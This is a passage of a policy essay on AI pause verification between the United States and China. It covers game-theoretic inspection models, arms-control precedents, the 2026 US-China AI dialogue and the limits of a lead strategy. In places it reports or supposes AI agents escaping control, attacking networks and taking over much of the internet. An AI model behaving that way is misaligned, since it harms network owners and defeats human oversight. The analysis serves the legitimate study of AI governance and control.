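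1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. That is enough to deter a government that goes by averages. But a cheat who went ahead anyway would succeed two times in three, which a defence minister might find hard to accept.

For a follower that cheats, "in time" means before it passes the leader's frozen position. The follower needs 12 months if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause, and less if it starts later, because both states keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A year into the pause, the visible gap between the two states is unchanged, but the follower's own research goes twice as fast. Its copying gets no faster, so the total time falls only to 8.6 months.

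Inspectors with less time have to look harder, which costs more. Neither state will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is all it gains from a pause compared with a race. Gan's figures imply these costs for each state:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
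| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither state would gain enough to pay them.

If inspections cost half as much, the deal would stay worthwhile until month 31.8. But the model no longer applies that late in the pause, because the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, no deal would be possible even at the start. If the leader needed two months to restart after catching a cheater, the deal would stop being worthwhile earlier, in month 10.9.

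Shared safety research and a verified pause also reinforce each other. If the deal requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that too, a pause becomes safer and so worth more to both states. They would then pay for inspections until month 25.5. Sharing research results without slowing down reduces the risk much less. When Gan assumes that the danger lasts until both states finish developing their AI, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 99% of the time. This falls to 94% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, and to 47% if the leader also pauses for a year.

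Plan A's pause would last five years, past all of these dates. To address this, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose making the growth in computing power reversible. Each state could hold a kill switch for the chips its rival had added since the deal, or build its new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Either arrangement would give a state more time to respond to cheating, but a rival or hackers could misuse the kill switch. States could instead stop adding chips during the pause, which in Gan's model would keep the time needed to catch up constant.

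### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan's dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose most of the other inputs. These include the price of inspections, how much each state values control over the future, and a risk of catastrophe of 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Other choices give very different results:

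| Change to the model | Last month in which the deal is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress by copying, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Rivals that are closer in capability have less time to catch each other cheating. Public Chinese models are now about three months behind American ones, half the lag that Gan assumes. As a rough guide, if catching up still took twice as long as the lag, the follower would need six months. The deal requires 6.9 months, so it could not begin. If inspections cost half as much, the deal would require only about 3.5 months and could begin.

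Greater danger does not always make the deal last longer. Gan takes the speed of AI progress from a scenario in which a race ends in catastrophe about 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. After six months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous and the threat would become believable, but the deal would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

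The model also assumes that the follower gains something important by passing the leader's frozen position. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. A follower would therefore have reason to cheat only if it could use a temporary lead, for example to attack. Gan also counts only the resources that inspections require and leaves out the danger of being seen, which Coe and Vaynman describe. That danger could make a deal impossible even if inspections were free.

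Even with these changes, if both states keep adding chips, each has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on. Inspections that are good enough in the first year may therefore not be good enough in the third.

### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Missiles and bombers are large and slow to build, and the treaties limited their number without abolishing them, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance. Satellites also helped to detect cheating. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

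These agreements were not permanent, despite good inspections. Russia suspended participation in New START, the last of the series, in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Gan also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies could develop substitutes for those chemicals. A state that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute, although it could keep using the AI it already had.

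The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the clearest failure. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that worked on weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but began to grasp the programme's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

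Mistrust seems to have been part of the reason. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up its own weapons. Because nobody could check the American promise, they had no reason to change their minds. Other states later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors could expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

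Verifying an AI pause would probably resemble missile control at first, because the largest data centres are easier to find than a laboratory that grows bacteria, and a frontier training run still needs thousands of specialised chips. But each improvement in training methods reduces the number of chips a secret programme would need. After enough years, inspectors could be looking for something closer to a small laboratory inside a legitimate company, the kind of place where the Soviet Union hid its weapons work. This is another reason a pause might become harder to verify over time, and why Barnett wants to restrict research as well as chips.

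Such an agreement would also require political will, which Scher and colleagues concede does not yet exist. In a 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as urgent security matters. He considered this failure a puzzle for the view that states care most about their own survival, since no state can outlive humanity. His explanation centred on rivalry between great powers.

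The first attempt to control nuclear weapons fits that pattern. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments understood the danger to everyone, but neither would accept a period in which the other had the advantage, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

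Katzke and Futerman doubt that such behaviour is irrational, since a state that holds back alone may face a more likely threat from its rival. If they are right, leaders need good evidence that the other side has stopped before they agree to a pause, but they do not need to become less selfish. Better verification might then create some of the missing political will.

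## What the United States and China have done

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They did so while competing over chips and models. Experts disagree about whether the two states are racing to superintelligence, and the answer affects how much an agreement between them could achieve.

### Is there a race to superintelligence?

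Much of the evidence for a race comes from the United States. The commission that called for a Manhattan-style programme in 2024 wanted it to be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

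Neither document commits the government to building superintelligence. The commission only advises Congress, and the Action Plan is mostly about building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology. The United States could win that contest without building a superintelligence. Trump compared the Genesis Mission, which he launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. His newer statements are harder to interpret because he now calls all AI "super intelligence".

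Some companies are more explicit about pursuing superintelligence. Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs in 2025. That September, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In his plan, AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself. He said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised over three years. Wu was speaking at his company's cloud computing conference, so he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious, but his plan shows that American companies are not the only ones with this goal.

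The Chinese government's own texts have different priorities:

| Date | Text | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan for AI | World-leading theory, technology and applications by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Account of a Politburo meeting | Attention to "general AI" and to its risks |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | AI geared to practical applications, with early warning and emergency response for its dangers |
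| August 2025 | State Council's "AI Plus" policy | More than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control |

The 2023 phrase is ambiguous because the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. None of these texts sets a date for superintelligence or presents it as a way to dominate other countries.

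Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and that acting as if it were could help start such a race. Rendall and his co-authors, who cite him, also think China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, blames American policy for much of the rivalry. He says researchers first proposed controlling access to chips to prevent anyone from misusing AI. American officials then applied the idea mainly to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. Triolo objects that the companies behind China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection with the country's armed forces. This only partly answers American worries, because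 an army can use a model that a civilian company built. He warns more persuasively that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI and were using Taiwanese chips to reach it, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

Decisions about chips are also hard to reconcile with an all-out race. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best, in return for 25% of the revenue. The US government would presumably have sold China no advanced chips if it believed that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. A Chinese government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably have wanted its companies to buy as many as they could.

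There are other explanations. American officials have defended chip sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so China may have wanted better chips than the H200. On November 16, Washington tightened its controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

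On this evidence, the US government is competing for a general lead in AI, some companies in both countries want superintelligence, and Beijing has not publicly made reaching it first a national goal. But public texts can't rule out a secret programme, and the ones in the table predate the rapid progress of 2026. China's shortage of chips also gives its government good reason to emphasise applications. Even if Beijing is not racing, Chinese companies could overtake the United States during an American pause.

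### How the fear of losing enters policy

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Amodei argued that regulation would require cooperation with China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power.

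Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media also dismissed this warning, accusing Amodei of "fearmongering" to benefit the United States.

American officials cited China, or the need to stay ahead, several times that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reported September 14 | Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |
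| September 24 | Trump | He wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", which is "China's position also" |
| September summit | Trump | He is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership |
| November 20 | Bessent | A continued American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models |

It is harder to tell whether fear of China causes the policy or just helps to justify it, because Trump gives other reasons too. On September 22 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote that the Justice Department was the country's guardrail. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A president who dislikes regulation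 anyway might still reject it if a deal with Beijing slowed China down, even though he would lose one of his arguments.

His claim that China shared his position is also doubtful. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Xi was not defending leaving AI alone, though he made no promise to slow its development.

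Talk of safety also serves China's interests. Roytburg suggests it lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promoted it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", an apparent reference to American chip controls. China can therefore use the same language to call for human control of AI and to press for the chips that would help it catch up.

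### From Bletchley to Beijing

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a summit that Britain organised. The declaration called for cooperation and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but it imposed no obligations. Triolo credits the meetings that followed with substantial progress over 18 months, including a network of government institutes that test advanced models.

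The two powers did not consistently support later declarations. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which the United States signed. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris where China introduced its own network of AI safety organisations.

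Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold direct talks on AI, which began in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, but their officials did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

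Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. They announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials in both countries had become more worried after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

Some people wanted the talks for competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to China would help the United States understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This motive can lead rivals to talk, but it also gives each of them a reason to reveal very little.

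### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. He also wanted a shared understanding of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, apparently not counting the talks in Geneva.

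After the summit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews quotes both:

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
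| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The versions match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The clearest difference is that the Chinese version does not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House said both sides had adopted it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official Chinese account of the November meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), uses "superintelligence" when it paraphrases Trump and "artificial intelligence" when it paraphrases Xi. This difference could matter later because a rule about "superintelligence" might cover every chatbot for one government and only hypothetical systems for the other.

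Neither version defines an incident or requires either government to report one. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made it easier to talk but did not require either government to use it. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The US-China channel comes with no such duty yet, and a loss of control over AI is harder to define than a possible nuclear explosion.

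A channel also works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. After an AI incident like the Medicare breach, a government might not know for weeks that it had anything to report.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning could give Beijing a reason to think the attack was an accident. Beijing would be more likely to believe the warning if the two governments had already exchanged reports about smaller incidents.

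### The exchange due in November

Negotiators left the details for the next exchange. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control. They could then set rules that the channel lacks, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

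Bessent's plans were less specific. On November 10 he said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

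After the summit on November 19, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account by Yang and Wang does not mention any session of the AI dialogue, guardrails or rules for the incident channel.

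As of December 5, there is no public sign that a separate session took place. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article, still described the next exchange as due in November. Officials might have met privately or counted the conversation between Trump and Xi as the exchange. The September talks on AI took place within trade negotiations, so a similar discussion in Shenzhen could have attracted little notice. But if officials agreed on definitions or reporting rules, they have not published them, and they would have little apparent reason to keep such a success secret.

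### Whether anything limits development

The two governments have announced no limit on how capable either country's AI may become. They have not capped computation, set a level of capability at which developers must pause, or required inspections. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The Shenzhen commitment on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI and does not restrict developers from making it more powerful.

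The measures that do slow development are American chip controls, which the United States imposed alone and which apply to China, not to American companies. They might lengthen the American lead, but they do not require anyone to use the extra time for safety. They also give China a grievance to raise whenever the two sides discuss AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes left unresolved at the November summit.

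Still, the United States and China began talks without first settling their other disputes. They agreed on an incident channel in September, while the chip controls were in force, and kept talking in November, three days after Washington had tightened the controls. This counts against Triolo's prediction in The Cairo Review that American policy towards China would keep preventing progress towards an international safety regime.

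An incident channel does not show that the two governments are close to a pause, because it requires little of either side and helps both even if each keeps trying to win. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and in Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both governments required models to pass the same tests before release, this would be their first agreement on a measure that could delay a product. Developers could still train more capable models and use them internally.

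## Whether a leading state could keep control alone

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not limited how capable AI may become. Some people think the talks don't need to, because a country that is far enough ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe and then set terms for everyone else.

If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend 18 months on safety and still be six months ahead when it went back to full speed. It would not need China to promise anything or allow inspections. It could then use its AI to defend against systems that escaped elsewhere, and offer other states a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on their own AI.

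### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets and keep a lead of years, because a lead of a month or two would leave no room for safety. He thought China would have good reason to accept a deal once an American victory was clearly coming.

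In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its adversaries would eventually prefer to join. His plan requires cooperation only among allies.

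By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But by 2026, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

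Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Until there was a deal with China, the US could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that if the US slowed more than that, Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

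In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, Amodei said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). So Amodei thinks a leader can use its lead to start slowing down before a rival agrees to, but he does not think it can do everything alone.

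For a leading state to keep control entirely by itself, five things would have to be true:

1. Its lead is longer than the safety work takes.
2. Rivals cannot erase the lead by stealing or copying its AI.
3. It spends the lead on safety.
4. No rival attacks before it finishes.
5. Once it has safe AI, it can stop dangerous AI elsewhere or persuade other states to accept limits.

### How much time a lead buys

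Public Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The AI Futures Project thinks even a year or two would be too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

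America's lead over China is larger in computing power than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth one to two years. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. If Chinese developers could no longer copy American work, the gap between models might grow towards the estimated one to two years.

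Copying also has an effect that helps a leader. A follower that relies on it slows down once the leader stops, which is how a six-month lead gives a halted leader 12 months in Gan's example. How much time a leader gains depends on how much the follower was copying. Let *u* be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If its own research continues at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

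(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

Applied to today's three-month gap, the formula gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time as a multiple of the lead | Catch-up time from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 months |
| 58% | 1.5 | 4.5 months |
| 80% | 2 | 6 months |
| 94% | 3 | 9 months |

These times are all less than a year. The United States might have more time if its companies' unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones, but Chinese companies could also have stronger unreleased models.

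### Why slowing down can backfire

A leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down can shrink its lead, which leaves less time for a pause later.

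In his main simulation, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader could cut the share of its computing power that it spends on making AI more capable from 50% to about 0.85% and still stay just ahead. If the leader cut that share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

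But a leader that moves so slowly gives its rival's AI time to become dangerous. Gan estimates the chance of catastrophe if the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does:

| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Total risk if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
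| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Caps its own risk in each month | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The last two rules lower the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% and 68% if Gan leaves the follower out, but with the follower racing, they make the world more dangerous than a full-speed race would. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is very capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower then has time to catch up, and two highly capable programmes run at the same time. A fixed limit on computing power for research spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls in the most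 dangerous months.

This matters for one of Amodei's proposals from November, that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The proposal resembles Gan's rule about older models. The size of any harm would depend on the length of the wait, and China could remove the problem by adopting the same rule. The AI Futures Project also prefers limits on computing power for research, but this is not independent support, because Gan takes several assumptions from its work.

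These scenarios are invented, and the exact percentages deserve little trust. For the main results, Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by using its AI to neutralise its rival's. Without that assumption, as the last column of the table shows, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The slowest leader then does best, because its rival has less to copy and more time for safety research before finishing. A careful leader therefore has to make its own AI safe and also deal with everyone else's.

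### Chip controls and stolen models

A leader that wants more time can try to slow its rival. Anthropic has repeatedly pressed for this. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control. In July 2026 the company asked for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with those rivals, so it has a commercial interest in controls as well as a safety argument for them.

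The controls seem to slow Chinese developers. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

In Gan's model, slowing the follower gains the leader a modest amount of time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough equivalent of chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9 months. If the leader used all of that extra time to lengthen its pause, the total risk would fall from 29% to 18%. Security against copying is not always the better tool, because in a simpler version of the model, a 10% cut in either copying or the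 follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. Gan does not estimate how hard these cuts would be to achieve.

A company that sells access to its models would find it hard to stop rivals from copying them, since rivals can train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, yet it still reported large-scale distillation in 2026. A developer could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for much of its research.

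Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, objects that chip controls grew out of a belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. If China concludes that the United States holds this belief, it has a reason to race, or at least to build a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict. Controls would then lengthen the American lead for some years but weaken American influence afterwards. China's small orders of H200 chips fit this account, though China might want its own chips anyway.

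It is less clear that export controls prevent talks, since the two governments kept talking after Washington tightened the controls in November. However, the controls could limit what the talks achieve. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Xi made looser controls one of his main requests in September, so Amodei's approach would rule out one of the most valuable things Washington could offer in return for inspections. But if the United States supplied chips and the deal then collapsed, it could not easily get them back.

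### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

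The voluntary steps so far are small. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if a company kept this up through the fastest stage of progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by only about two months. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

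The American government may be even less willing to give up its lead. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). An official who believes that will think each month spent on safety brings the worst outcome closer. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. If estimates range from three to eight months, a cautious government would plan on three, and might not want to risk even those.

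### Setting terms for others

In May, Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But the talks continued that autumn, after the gap between the two countries' public models had probably narrowed. Shared alarm about AI-assisted hacking could explain the talks at least as well as the American lead.

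Discussing guardrails is also much easier than accepting limits that a rival has set. The United States could not impose its 1946 plan for international control on the Soviet Union, even when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that superintelligence would be a far greater advantage than a few bombs, but a greater advantage would also give a rival more to fear from letting the leader finish. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", which is when a preventive attack is most tempting.

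Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the assumption that China would keep racing whatever the United States did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. If he is right, the United States could slow down by more than its lead without falling behind. Relying on this would be risky without a way to check what Chinese developers were doing.

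Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under this plan, relying on a lead is a fallback if diplomacy fails. But with a lead of a few months, negotiators would have very little time.

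### Who would control the winner's AI

Even if a leading state kept its AI under control, there might be no check on the people who controlled it. *Against racing to AGI* lists this among the catastrophic risks of a race, because a person or small group with a decisive advantage could use it to dominate everyone else. At home, a president whose AI could replace soldiers, police and officials would no longer need their consent. Secrecy would make this easier, since a project hidden from China would also be hidden from most of Congress and the public.

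According to The Decoder, Amodei's essay of June 2026 treats the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of AI tyranny. A coalition of democracies might reduce the risk of tyranny if several governments shared control of the AI and each could block its misuse. It would help much less if one member owned the data centres and the others only supplied parts.

Somebody would still be able to correct the system or shut it down, so this is not loss of control over AI in the usual sense. But it weakens the case for a lead. That case rests largely on the belief that a democracy would use superintelligence better than a dictatorship, and a country that won the race might not remain a democracy.

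A deal between rivals does not remove the danger. If the United States and China jointly controlled the only superintelligence, each might stop the other from dominating the world, but neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens from their own government. One of the AI Futures Project's tabletop games ended much like this, with a dictator in Washington. A pause is safer in this respect while it lasts, because nobody has a superintelligence to monopolise. When it ends, both countries would still need courts, legislatures and armed forces able to refuse orders from whoever controls the AI.

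## Whether companies and technical problems matter more

In both the case for an international deal and the case for an American lead, governments are the main actors. Critics of the claim that loss of control depends on international relations doubt this for different reasons. Some blame competition between companies in the same country, some think the outcome depends on how hard alignment is, and some expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope.

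### Competition between American companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and would continue to if China stopped developing AI. Companies would race each other even under a world government. If that competition creates most of the risk of losing control of AI, a treaty with China would not address the main cause.

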